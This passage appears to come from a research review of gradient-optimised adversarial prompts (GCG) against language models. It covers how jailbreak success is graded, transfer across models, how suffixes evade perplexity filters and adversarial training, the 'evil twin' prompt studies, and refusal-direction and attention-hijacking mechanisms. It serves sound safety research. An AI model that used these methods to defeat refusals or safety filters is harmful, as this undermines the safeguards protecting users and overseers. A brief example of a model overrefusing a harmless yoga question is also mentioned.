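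### Does safety training affect these inputs?

Toxic sentences were easier to force than Wikipedia sentences on all four models, by 6 to 15 percentage points, even though developers had trained both model families to avoid toxic output. Cherepanova and Zou infer that such models may lack alignment for inputs unlike those in their training data.

They also found that the toxic statements and the Wikipedia sentences, the two easiest sets to force, had the lowest average perplexity of the four. The toxic statements may instead have been easy to force because their wording is predictable. In that case, safety training could have made them considerably harder to force than they would otherwise have been, and they would still be the easiest set. A better test would force the same sentences from one model before and after its safety training, since the published comparison is between kinds of text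 that also differ in other ways.

But the evidence about perplexity is limited too. It consists of averages for four sets of text, and Cherepanova and Zou found no clear trend among individual sentences.

A further comparison in the paper supports their inference better than the success rates do. They measured how probable each target became after a plain request to repeat it, and how probable it became after an optimised prompt. The figures for Llama-2-7B are average losses per token, so lower means more probable:

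| Prompt | Wikipedia | News | Email | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Repeat this sentence: …" | 1.90 | 1.92 | 2.30 | 2.50 |
| Optimised prompt | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.48 |

The toxic sentences were the least probable of the four sets after a plain request but the most probable after an optimised prompt, and Llama-2-13B showed the same reversal. Predictable wording alone cannot explain this, because it should have made the toxic sentences easy to elicit both ways. Safety training evidently made Llama-2 less likely to repeat them on request, but this effect was not visible with the inputs the search found.

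Such training may still have some effect on unreadable inputs. The Harry Potter experiment tested one model on the same targets before and after further training, and the training nearly halved the success rate. So a change to the weights can affect strings that nobody included in the training data. The toxic sentences show only that safety training posed no special obstacle to this search.

### What counts as a success

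Requiring an exact match makes success easy to check, but it misses partial effects. One target in *Talking Nonsense* described an album by the Russian pop group Glukoza. Vicuna-7B reproduced the sentence nearly to the end, then named another band. This counted as a failure, although the prompt had clearly steered the model.

Jailbreaks have no single correct reply to match, so the original GCG experiments, and many since, counted any reply as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". A search can easily satisfy this test without producing a jailbreak. When Geiping and colleagues tried to optimise a string directly for the absence of stock refusals, Llama-2 still refused, but in imitation Shakespearean language, such as calling the user a "scurvy knave", that the list did not cover.

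Researchers now often give the reply to another language model to grade. StrongREJECT, a widely used set of grading instructions, asks whether the reply refuses ($r=1$ if so, otherwise 0), how specific it is and how convincing it is, each on a scale from 1 to 5. With $s$ for specificity and $c$ for convincingness, the score is

$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

A refusal therefore scores 0. If the threshold is 0.5, a reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness passes with a score of 0.625. A vague reply rated 2 on both fails with 0.25, though it would have counted as a success if replies were only checked against a list of refusal phrases.

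Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the results depend on this choice. They ran GCG for 250 steps on 50 harmful requests and scored the replies with a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained on human preferences, and a Qwen3 model following the StrongREJECT instructions. The figures in brackets are for the same requests without a suffix.

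| Model | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 34% (0%) | 4% (0%) | 18% (0%) |
| Vicuna-7B | 90% (30%) | 36% (4%) | 34% (24%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% (8%) | 24% (0%) | 28% (0%) |

Vicuna's 90 per cent, measured by refusal phrases, overstates the failure of its safety training. By the StrongREJECT grading, 34 per cent of requests succeeded with the suffix and 24 per cent without it, so the suffix added only ten points. The two measures differed most on another method, which translates the request into a language with little training data. It scored 96 per cent by refusal phrases and 2.7 per cent by StrongREJECT. When the researchers read 50 of Vicuna's final replies, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

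Graded judges make mistakes too. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated evaluators with human labels on two sets of replies. On the first set, 400 replies to GCG and four other attacks, StrongREJECT agreed with the human verdict 89.5 per cent of the time. The best evaluator, JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions, reached 92.3 per cent, though its developers had compiled that set. On the second set, 330 replies with no outright refusals, people agreed with only about 65 per cent of the successes counted by the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark. Mu ran StrongREJECT with a different grading model from the one Nguyen and colleagues used, so these results don't confirm the figures in the table.

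*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which introduced the instructions, found that earlier automated tests greatly overstated the success of jailbreaks compared with human judgement. One reason it gives is that jailbreaks that make a model less likely to refuse also tend to make its answers worse.

The number of attempts matters as much as the judge. If a request has a probability $p$ of succeeding on each independent try, the probability of at least one success in $K$ tries is

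$$1-(1-p)^K$$

To credit a suffix with an output, one has to know how often the model produces that output without it. A request that works once in a hundred times has about a 60 per cent chance of working at least once in 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B 50 unaltered requests, 100 times each, at an ordinary setting for random sampling. The model replied at least once without a refusal phrase to every request, and gave a reply that passed the StrongREJECT grading to half of them. Some of the replies were incoherent, and picking the best of a hundred gives a judge more chances to be wrong. Even so, repeating a plain request scored higher than adding a GCG suffix and sampling one reply per request.

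These choices and the luck of each search help explain why published results disagree. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists GCG success rates ranging from 23.7 to 88 per cent for the same model, Llama-2-7B, on requests from AdvBench. The highest rate appears to be Zou and colleagues' result for a shared suffix, measured on the same 25 requests they had used to optimise it.

### Success rates on newer models

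Models of about the same size differ greatly in how often the same procedure succeeds on them. With GPT-4 judging the replies, the suffixes that Eddoubi and colleagues optimised succeeded 94 per cent of the time on Mistral, 40 per cent on Llama-2 and 11 per cent on DeepSeek's model. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, report a similar figure of 43.7 per cent on Llama-2, using ordinary GCG with one shared suffix on 200 new requests. Without further optimisation, the suffixes fitted to Llama-2 succeeded 79 per cent of the time on Mistral-7B and 5.8 per cent on Gemma-7B. A suffix can evidently succeed more often on another model than on the one it was optimised for, if the other model is less resistant to begin with.

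Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, argue that larger models are harder to attack. With GPT-4o as the judge, GCG succeeded on 62.6 per cent of AdvBench requests to a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9 per cent to a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion, and 4 per cent to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion. But the models come from three developers, and GPT-OSS-20B writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, so differences other than size could account for the result. The search was also short. It tried 20,000 strings (200 steps of 100 candidates), compared with 256,000 in the original experiments. On a separate set of coding requests, the success rate on GPT-OSS-20B was 12.3 per cent.

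In a cleaner test, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, compared models within one family. They attacked Qwen2.5 chat models of up to 14 billion parameters, counting only requests that the model had refused before the attack. The attacks' success rate fell steadily as model size increased. They also attacked models they had trained to classify text, with no safety training, and found that larger models were not reliably harder to fool. For film reviews, GCG's success rate fell from almost 100 per cent on the smallest model in the Pythia family to under 20 per cent on one with 12 billion parameters. For spam, one model was easier to fool than another despite having over fifty times as many parameters, and for comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Howe and colleagues think that larger chat models resist better because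 they learn more from each example during safety training.

For almost every model they studied, success also rose smoothly with the amount of computation the attacker spent. A better search algorithm alone can raise it too. *Claudini* gives an example with GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The best existing algorithm made it mislabel 47.5 per cent of a set of harmful messages, and the best new one 80 per cent. Forcing a short verdict is easier than eliciting a full answer, so this doesn't contradict the 4 per cent that Tan and colleagues found on the related chat model.

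Published rates for reasoning models are still few, and on the leading commercial models outside researchers can measure only transfer.

### Gradient search compared with other automated methods

Other automated attacks search over readable text. PAIR has one language model repeatedly rewrite a request in response to the target's replies, and AutoDAN generates variations on a prompt with a genetic algorithm. Another family rewords the request using persuasion techniques. Nguyen and colleagues compared eight methods on the three models. When responses were graded with the StrongREJECT instructions, persuasion succeeded on average 52.7 per cent of the time, AutoDAN 36.7, GCG 26.7 (fourth of the eight) and PAIR 20.7. The trained classifier reversed the order of three of these methods, with 46 per cent for PAIR, 21.3 for GCG and 6.7 for persuasion.

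The comparison was uneven, since up to five replies per request could be graded for persuasion and only one for GCG, but GCG used gradients and hundreds of optimisation steps. The results at least show that access to the weights doesn't always make gradient-guided search the strongest attack. The distinctive advantage of gradient-guided search is precision, since persuasion is unlikely to make a model print a particular 15-digit number.

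Resistance to one kind of search is also weak evidence of resistance to the other. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) compared a model trained on worked examples with reasoning to a model trained by reinforcement learning without reasoning. The reasoning model was safer under GCG, but the other was safer under PAIR. With a reasoning model, the searcher must also choose which part of the output to target. In this experiment, the researchers optimised the string to alter the reasoning, expecting this to influence the answer.

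### What attempts at defence reveal about the strings

A perplexity filter rejects any input to which a language model assigns too low a probability. It easily catches strings from plain GCG. The strings in *Talking Nonsense* had an average loss of about 11.7 per token under Llama-2-7B, practically the same as random tokens, compared with 4.1 for the plain requests. They are improbable because GCG's search objective does not reward fluent text. BEAST, a method that needs no gradients, builds its suffix from tokens that a language model predicts are likely to come next. Howe and colleagues found that a random sample of BEAST suffixes got past their filter. An input can therefore have this kind of effect without being wildly improbable, so the strangeness of GCG's strings cannot be the whole explanation.

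Adversarial training continues a model's training on inputs that an attack has found, paired with the correct outputs. Howe and colleagues found that attacks given more computation kept succeeding against classifiers retrained this way, which suggests that the strings exploit more than a few isolated faults. For every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the computation used for training, the attacker could keep a success rate of 2 per cent with less than double the computation for the search. This advantage shrank as models grew, and it might eventually disappear if the trend continues.

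*Claudini* reports a similar result for Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model whose developers trained it to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted text. The target was the single word "Hacked". The best existing algorithm, after tuning, made the model produce it in 82 per cent of cases, and a new algorithm did so in every case.

*Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) describes training methods that lowered GCG's success rate in every variant tested, but the strings that the search found still had no readable connection to the text they elicited. One example from the untrained baseline uses a simple story about a boy who hopes that someone will help him. The story's real continuation had a loss of 11.6 after the original text and 10.1 after a string of nonsense, so the model predicted the continuation slightly better after the nonsense.

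## Does the model find meaning in strings that people cannot read?

The nonsense string made a line of a story slightly more predictable than the story's own opening did. The string may be noise that happens to push the network's activations the right way, regardless of what its tokens mean in ordinary text. Or it may carry content that people can't make out, which the model uses much as it would use the content of a sentence.

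Small changes to a string should have different effects depending on whether the string is noise or the model uses its content. If a string containing "Ireland" is noise, replacing that token with "Irish" should weaken the string's effect about as much as replacing it with "seven". If the model uses the content, "Irish" should weaken the effect less, and "Norway" might change the output to one about Norway. Some tokens in a string could also be noise while the model uses the content of others. Most of the tests use harmless prompts and compare an unreadable prompt with a readable one that leads to the same output.

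### Unreadable prompts that match readable ones

An unreadable prompt can do nearly the same job as a readable one, as Melamed, McCabe and colleagues found in *Prompts have evil twins* (2023). A single target string can't define the job, because a model could answer "Describe the star formation process" in countless ways, some much more probable than others. They therefore compared the probabilities of all possible replies, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p^{*}$ is the original prompt, $p$ the new one and $d$ a possible reply, then

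$$\mathrm{KL}(p^{*}\,\|\,p)=\sum_{d}P(d\mid p^{*})\,\log\frac{P(d\mid p^{*})}{P(d\mid p)}$$

Suppose only two replies are possible, and the original prompt leads to "yes" 80 per cent of the time and "no" 20 per cent. For a prompt that leads to "yes" 60 per cent of the time, the divergence is $0.8\log(0.8/0.6)+0.2\log(0.2/0.4)$, or about 0.09. For a prompt that leads to "yes" 10 per cent of the time, it is about 1.36. The divergence is zero only when both prompts give every reply the same probability.

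Nobody can add up all the replies to a real prompt, so Melamed and colleagues sampled 100 replies to the original and averaged the logarithm over those. The search can't change the probabilities under the original prompt, so minimising the divergence comes down to lowering the new prompt's total loss on the 100 replies. GCG can do this in the same way as it lowers the total loss over many requests. For comparison, they showed GPT-4 the same replies and asked it to guess the prompt. Four of their examples, from the chat model Vicuna-7B, give the divergence from the original prompt for GPT-4's guess and for the "evil twin" that the search found:

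| Original prompt | GPT-4's guess | Evil twin | Readable words in the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | 16.3 | 4.4 | "of stars" |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | 19.4 | 3.7 | "aerate soil", "ways" |
| Create a data model for a driver on a car-sharing platform | 15.9 | 1.6 | "data model for a driver on a" |
| Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI. | 14.0 | 4.3 | "caused", "To use", "AI" |

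A divergence of 4.4 means that a typical reply to the original prompt is about 80 times less probable after the twin. Over a reply of 100 tokens, that is a drop of about 4 per cent per token, compared with 15 per cent for GPT-4's guess. This comparison slightly overstates the twins' advantage, because GPT-4 couldn't measure how close its guess was, and its question about stars ("What leads to the creation of new stars?") asks for nearly the same information as the original. A prompt can also lower its divergence by matching the style and opening words of the replies, so divergence doesn't measure shared meaning alone.

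The words in the last column favour the content reading, but some of them may be left over from the search's starting point. The search did best when it started from GPT-4's guess instead of arbitrary tokens. The twin of the prompt about AI contains "caused", which is in GPT-4's guess but not in the original, so the word probably came from the guess. Over 100 prompts, searches that started from the guess ended up closer to the original than the guess itself 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for searches that started from arbitrary tokens. So a search can do about as well as a decent guess without a readable starting point, but the closest twins are readable prompts that the search has partly overwritten. This makes it less surprising that twins made for Vicuna also drew relevant answers from several commercial models.

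The overwritten parts still affect the output, since overwriting them lowered the divergence. Melamed and colleagues tested whether a few related words drive the output and the odd-looking tokens don't matter. They replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a marker for an unknown word, and the replies generally shifted more for the twins than for the original prompts. But no particular foreign fragment seems necessary. When they restricted the search to tokens that occur in English text, which removed nearly half the vocabulary, the twins matched the originals about as well as before.

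### What the individual tokens do

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, analysed such prompts token by token. They gave passages from Wikipedia to Pythia-6.9B, a model with no chat training, and recorded how it continued them. They excluded continuations that resembled the real text, since the model might have memorised it. For each remaining continuation, they used a variant of GCG to find a ten-token prompt that produced exactly the same text. The search objective included the continuation but nothing from the original passage. This produced 208 triples of original prompt, optimised prompt and continuation. The original prompts averaged 39 tokens and the continuations 8.

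In one triple, the original prompt introduces a film critic and ends with an opening quotation mark. The model continues: "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The optimised prompt for this sentence contains "critics" and "Ryan" among fragments such as "SP" and "embry", and also ends with a quotation mark.

Rakotonirina and colleagues first deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73.2 per cent of the optimised prompts, by 2.6 tokens on average, so about a fifth of all the tokens were unnecessary. The film prompt still worked without "proper", "SP", "184" and one other fragment. Unnecessary tokens are to be expected because the search has to fill ten positions even when fewer would be enough. The result is compatible with the fragility that Cherepanova and Zou observed, because deleting one token at random should still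 break about four prompts in five.

The last token almost always mattered, and replacing it with almost any other token ruined the continuation. It is also the part of the prompt that looks most like language. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the optimised prompts never occur in the Pile, the text collection Pythia was trained on. But the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the continuation's first is typically about as common there as a pair from ordinary text. Another prompt contains "throne" and "Somerset" and ends in "where", and the model continues "he was arrested and imprisoned in the Tower of London". The model learned such transitions from ordinary text, and the search makes use of them.

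They then tried replacing each remaining token in the shortened prompts with each of the 10,000 most common tokens. Most replacements damaged the continuation badly, but 76.4 per cent of tokens had at least one substitute that left it unchanged. The number of substitutes varied widely, with an average of 303 and a median of 15. Tokens with few substitutes are *keywords*, and their substitutes tend to have a related meaning. For example, "Irish" could replace "Ireland", and "Iran" could replace "Tehran", though the relation is often looser, as with "then" for "before". Tokens with many substitutes are *fillers*. Deleting a filler changes the output, but many unrelated fragments, digits or surnames can replace it.

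The keywords behave as expected if the content reading is right. Some replacements change the continuation to match. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in one prompt, the model wrote that something was the largest city in Canada instead of Arizona. Such neat cases are unusual, since only about 3 per cent of the replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation. In these cases, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old word 59 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent of the time for the token it replaced.

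Fillers are hard to explain either as carriers of meaning or as parts of a finely tuned disturbance to the network. A filler's presence matters but its identity hardly does, so it can't carry much content. A finely tuned disturbance would also be unlikely to survive so many different substitutions. Perhaps a filler only keeps the tokens around it at the right distance from each other. Shuffling the tokens destroyed nearly all resemblance to the original continuation, even with the last token left in place, so their order matters and the prompts are more than lists of keywords.

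Melamed and colleagues' test with the unknown-word marker does not necessarily contradict the finding that many tokens are idle or easy to replace, because the two tests measure different things. The marker is a single, unusual replacement that may itself do harm, whereas Rakotonirina and colleagues tried thousands of replacements and needed only one to work. The KL divergence is also sensitive to small shifts in probability that leave the most probable continuation unchanged.

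The four researchers also looked at the whole prompt and its continuation and labelled the tokens they thought were important. The tokens they picked had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the others, so their intuitions were fairly good. But they knew the output and had designed the study, so this shows only that people can see the connection in hindsight. Predicting the output from the prompt alone would be much harder.

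The original Wikipedia prompts gave similar results in the same tests. Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten over 99 per cent of them, by an average of 61 per cent of their tokens, and what remained was often ungrammatical. The last token mattered even more than in the optimised prompts, and the other tokens again included keywords and fillers. This is the study's best evidence for the content reading, because it suggests that optimised prompts work in ways that ordinary prompts also do. If the model needs only parts of a well-formed sentence to continue it, a search can find a working prompt that contains similar parts but is not a well-formed sentence.

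### Same output, different activations

Two prompts can lead to similar replies through different processing. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, made twins for 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters, and for a small model with a whole-word vocabulary that they trained on simple children's stories. They kept only twins with a divergence of 10 or less.

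The twins are easier to inspect when they contain whole words. One original prompt is "Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed." When the researchers deleted each of its tokens in turn, the full stop mattered by far the most, followed by "Bob" and "picture". In its twin, an exclamation mark mattered most, followed by "Timothy" and "Pete". The twin also contains "display", "colours" and "show", so it has a boy's name and a few words about showing something colourful, but no sentence connecting them.

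Twins contain rarer tokens than natural prompts do, at least for the two models whose training text the researchers could check. The researchers suggest that rare tokens appear too seldom in training for a model to learn them properly, which might give the search a stronger signal. A more mundane explanation is that most tokens in any vocabulary are rare, so a search that samples from long lists of candidates will pick many of them by chance.

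The researchers then trained probes to tell twins from natural prompts using the activations at the last token. The probes were highly accurate, even when they could use only a few neurons. They may be detecting the unusual tokens that twins often end in, but this is probably not the whole explanation. Random prompts should also end in unusual tokens, yet probes trained to tell them from natural prompts did little better than chance.

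In most layers, disabling the neurons that best separate the twins from natural prompts disrupts the model's predictions about equally for both. Melamed, McCabe and Huang set these neurons to zero, one layer at a time, and counted how many of the ten most probable next tokens stayed in the top ten. This did far more damage than disabling random neurons. The similar effect on both kinds of prompt surprised them, because they had expected the twins to be more sensitive. The success of the probes had seemed to favour the noise reading, because it suggested that unreadable prompts work through neurons that ordinary prompts hardly need. If that were so, disabling those neurons should have hurt the twins much more.

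The model therefore uses the separating neurons for both readable and unreadable prompts, though not necessarily for the same purpose. The researchers chose the neurons whose average activation differed most between the two, and these may simply be neurons with large values that later layers always depend on.

They also converted the activations at each layer into a provisional prediction of the next token and compared these predictions within each pair of prompts. In chat-trained models, the predictions were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. The final convergence was expected, because the researchers had discarded pairs with very different outputs. The divergence in the middle layers is evidence against a strong version of the content reading, according to which the network first decodes a twin into its readable counterpart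 and then processes it as that sentence.

### Scrambled facts and surviving keywords

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) go furthest in claiming that models find meaning in unreadable strings, in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They turned short passages into unreadable strings, added a readable question after each, and tested whether models could answer it. They used 100 passages about invented companies and people, so that models could not answer from memory, and 100 easy arithmetic problems. Five models that were not used in the search for the strings, including GPT-4o, kept on average 82.0 per cent of their original accuracy on the first set and 61.6 per cent on the second.

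These figures are less remarkable given how Duan and colleagues made the strings. They started with the words of the original passage in shuffled order, with exclamation marks inserted among them. They then changed one token at a time to make two other models more likely to reconstruct the passage, and removing an informative word would rarely help with that. One problem begins "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." Its unreadable version still contains every word of that sentence at least once, including all the numbers.

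The questions also help the model. In one passage, a company called EcoGardens launches a new sustainable packaging initiative, and one of the questions is which company launched it. The question supplies everything except the name, which is still in the unreadable string. A model can answer correctly by copying the only company name in the string.

Duan and colleagues did run the obvious control, which is to test the shuffled starting strings. The average accuracy of the five models was:

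| Form of the passage | Invented facts | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |
| Unreadable string found by the search | 80% | 54% |

The shuffled words alone preserve 55 per cent of the original accuracy on the first set and 30 per cent on the second, so retained keywords can account for about two thirds of the first headline figure and half of the second. The search added the remaining 26 to 28 percentage points, presumably by improving the order of the words or adding tokens that show how they belong together, such as which number goes with the starfish. Some of its replacements also have a suitable meaning. The EcoGardens string contains the French "nouvelles" in place of "new" and the German "packstoff", a packing material, in place of "packaging".

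Another experiment, which is less convincing, compares the unreadable strings with bare keywords. Duan and colleagues kept only the 70 per cent of tokens in each arithmetic problem that most influenced the model. Four models answered 12 to 25 per cent of these shortened problems correctly, compared with 41 to 75 per cent of the unreadable strings. But in the example they print, the dropped tokens include the number 14, which is needed to work out the number of arms in the problem. The gap may therefore reflect missing facts more than any special quality of the unreadable strings.

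They also fine-tuned models on 1,000 instructions in unreadable form, each paired with its normal answer. These models did about as well as models trained on the readable instructions, and generally better than models trained on random tokens or no instructions. They did not train a model on shuffled instructions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the original words that survived in the strings from the effect of whatever the search added.

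Duan and colleagues report among their study's limitations that performance was much worse when they barred the original tokens from the search and started it without them. Models do recover meaning from these strings, but they seem to get most of it from words that people can also read.

### From matched prompts to jailbreak suffixes

In all four studies, the unreadable string replaces readable text, so it has to supply the topic of the reply. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes jailbreak suffixes, which only have to change how the model treats a readable instruction that already states the topic. In *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, Rando and Vaiter (2026) report that strings that force a set opening without any readable request are harder to find than suffixes, so the meaning of the request evidently helps an ordinary jailbreak succeed.

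The last-token effect is unlikely to carry over in its simple form. A suffix can't form a familiar pair with the start of the reply, because the chat template's tokens come between them.

Idle tokens also seem to be less common once a model has had chat training. Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten 60 per cent of the optimised prompts on OLMo-7B, another open model, but only 27 per cent on its instruction-tuned version. Jailbreak suffixes also seem to contain few idle tokens. In *Mask-GCG*, Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025) find that most of the tokens in these suffixes matter and only a small share can be removed. Some tokens may still matter much more than others. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines suffixes from an existing collection and points to a few critical tokens that strongly affect internal features connected with refusal.

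Some evidence suggests that suffixes have recognisable content. Rakotonirina and colleagues report that Geiping and colleagues found fragments of instructions, in several languages, in their attack strings. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, looked for content in the activations instead. They had language models write matched stories about 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception, and used the difference between the average activations for the two sides of each pair as the direction of that concept. Adding a suffix to a harmful request moved the activations along several safety-related directions before the model produced any output. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher, as if the model were processing the suffix as coded text.

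That interpretation needs caution because the measurement covers the request and the suffix together, at the last token before the reply. A shift towards a concept such as "harmful-content generation" may therefore only mean that the model is about to comply. Scherbakov and colleagues also warn that a high value on one direction can come from a related one, and they selected the largest shifts from more than a thousand candidates. Based on the studies of twins, readable fragments probably matter when a suffix contains them, but those studies give no reason to expect such fragments in every suffix.

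## What happens inside the model when a suffix works?

A suffix that moves a model's activations towards compliance could work in several ways. It might stop the model from representing the request as harmful, or it might leave that representation intact but still prevent a refusal. It might also only make an agreeable opening likely, after which the model continues as it usually would. To tell these apart, researchers first needed a way to measure how close a model is to refusing before it generates any text.

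### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a measure in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the template tokens after the instruction, where the model has processed the whole request but hasn't begun its reply. For a given layer and position, let $\mu$ be the average activation for the harmful instructions and $\nu$ the average for the harmless ones. The difference of the means is

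$$r=\mu-\nu$$

If activations consisted of only two numbers, with averages of $(3,1)$ for harmful and $(1,1)$ for harmless instructions, $r$ would be $(2,0)$.

Each combination of layer and template position has its own $r$. The researchers tried them all on 64 further instructions and kept one for each model, looking for a direction that stopped refusals when they removed it, caused refusals when they added it, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour very little. They then tested this *refusal direction* on new instructions.

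Adding it means replacing each activation $h$ at the chosen layer with $h+r$, which in the example turns the harmless average into the harmful one. The models then refused even harmless requests. Gemma 7B, a chat model from Google, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses could be dangerous. When the researchers instead ablated the direction at every layer and position, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Their scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, so the ablation had not simply damaged the models.

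In Llama-2, though, something besides this direction also reduces harmful replies. With the direction removed, the 7-billion-parameter model complied with 79.9 per cent of the HarmBench requests when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6 per cent when it had its default one. The figures for the 70-billion-parameter model were 62.9 and 4.4 per cent.

What the direction represents is also uncertain. Arditi and colleagues call it the "refusal direction" because of what it does, and acknowledge that it may represent something like harm or danger. Their two sets of instructions differ both in how harmful they are and in whether the models refuse them. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same method to two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but compares prompts the model refused with prompts it didn't. This comes closer to isolating refusal, although the refused prompts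 are presumably still more harmful on average.

Later work has also qualified the idea of a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unsafe, too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found families of directions that can each control refusal. One direction may therefore be enough to control refusal without fully accounting for it.

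### What a suffix does to this direction

Arditi and colleagues then examined one adversarial suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each of them alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the reply, they measured the cosine similarity between the activations $h$ and the refusal direction,

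$$\cos(h,r)=\frac{h\cdot r}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was high for the plain requests and stayed high with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

If the direction controls refusal, we should expect a low value whenever the model complies, whatever made it comply, so this result is limited evidence of how the suffix works. The researchers' next measurement is more informative. Attention in each layer consists of several *heads*, which run in parallel and weigh the earlier positions differently. The researchers picked the eight heads whose output contributed most to the refusal direction. With the adversarial suffix, these heads contributed much less to it, and their attention moved from the request to the suffix. A random suffix didn't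 have this effect.

Arditi and colleagues describe this analysis as preliminary because it covers one suffix on one small model. They also took measurements without intervening on the model, so the analysis doesn't show that the shift in attention caused the model to comply.

### Blocking and restoring the suffix's influence

Only attention moves information between positions, so researchers can test whether a suffix works through a particular route by blocking that route. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif did this in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They collected 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B-it, a chat model with 2 billion parameters, and combined them with 741 harmful instructions to get nearly 900,000 prompts. The suffixes came from 300 searches, and most were intermediate strings rather than final results, so they are less varied than their number suggests. A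 classifier scored the replies from 0 to 1, and scores of 0.65 or more counted as successes. Although each search had used a single request, most suffixes worked on more than 2 per cent of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 per cent.

The researchers reran 1,000 successful attacks with part of the attention blocked, a method called *attention knockout*. When they stopped the template tokens from attending to the suffix in every layer, nearly all the attacks failed. Stopping other positions from attending to it, such as the opening words of the reply, only occasionally made an attack fail.

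The model predicts the first word of its reply at the last template token, so the block might have worked only because it prevented the model from beginning with "Sure". To check this, the researchers forced the reply to begin with "Sure", or with spaces, punctuation or extra template tokens. Nearly all the attacks still failed.

They also tried to restore the effect by patching. They matched 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same instruction. During each failed run, they replaced the attention outputs at the template tokens with those from the successful run. Most of these attacks then succeeded, even though the prompt still contained the unsuccessful suffix. Extending the patch into the reply raised the success rate slightly, and most of that increase came within the first few tokens.

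The two experiments are good evidence that the suffix works through the template tokens, but weaker evidence about what it delivers there. A position's attention weights must add up to one, so blocking the suffix gives the request more weight. An attack could therefore fail because the model lost something the suffix supplied, or because of the extra weight on the request. The patch has a similar problem, since it replaced everything that attention delivered to the template tokens, including whatever came from the request.

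### How much the suffix contributes

To measure the contributions separately, Ben-Tov and colleagues used the fact that a layer's attention output at a position is a sum of vectors, one from each position it can draw on. Let $y_i$ be the vector from position $i$ to the last template token, and let $y$ be the sum of them all. The *dominance score* of a group of tokens $T$ is

$$D_T=\frac{\left(\sum_{i\in T}y_i\right)\cdot y}{y\cdot y}$$

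The score is the group's share of the output, counting only the part of its contribution that lies along the total. Suppose the suffix contributes $(3,1)$, the request $(0,1)$ and the rest of the prompt $(1,0)$. The total $y$ is $(4,2)$, so $y\cdot y$ is 20. The suffix scores $(3\times4+1\times2)/20=0.7$, the request 0.1 and the rest 0.2. The scores always add up to 1.

The researchers attached GCG suffixes and five other kinds of suffix, of similar length, to the same 30 harmful requests. The other kinds were random text, irrelevant facts, instructions about style, forceful demands to begin with a greeting, and forceful demands to begin by agreeing, which is a common hand-written jailbreak. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as the other kinds, and the contribution of the request shrank. In one prompt plotted layer by layer,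 the request's contribution began to shrink after the seventh layer, and the suffix supplied nearly all the attention output in some layers after the fifteenth. The researchers call this *hijacking*. Because the hand-written jailbreaks showed it less strongly, hijacking may be peculiar to optimised suffixes rather than necessary for all jailbreaks.

Dominance also helps predict which suffixes work on many requests. For 350 suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues compared the average dominance score in one layer with universality, the share of instructions on which the suffix succeeded. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if both measures put the suffixes in the same order, reached 0.55 in layer 20. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 100 suffixes, it reached 0.62 in layer 21. The correlation remained when they measured dominance only on prompts that the model had refused, so it isn't just a by-product of successful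 attacks.

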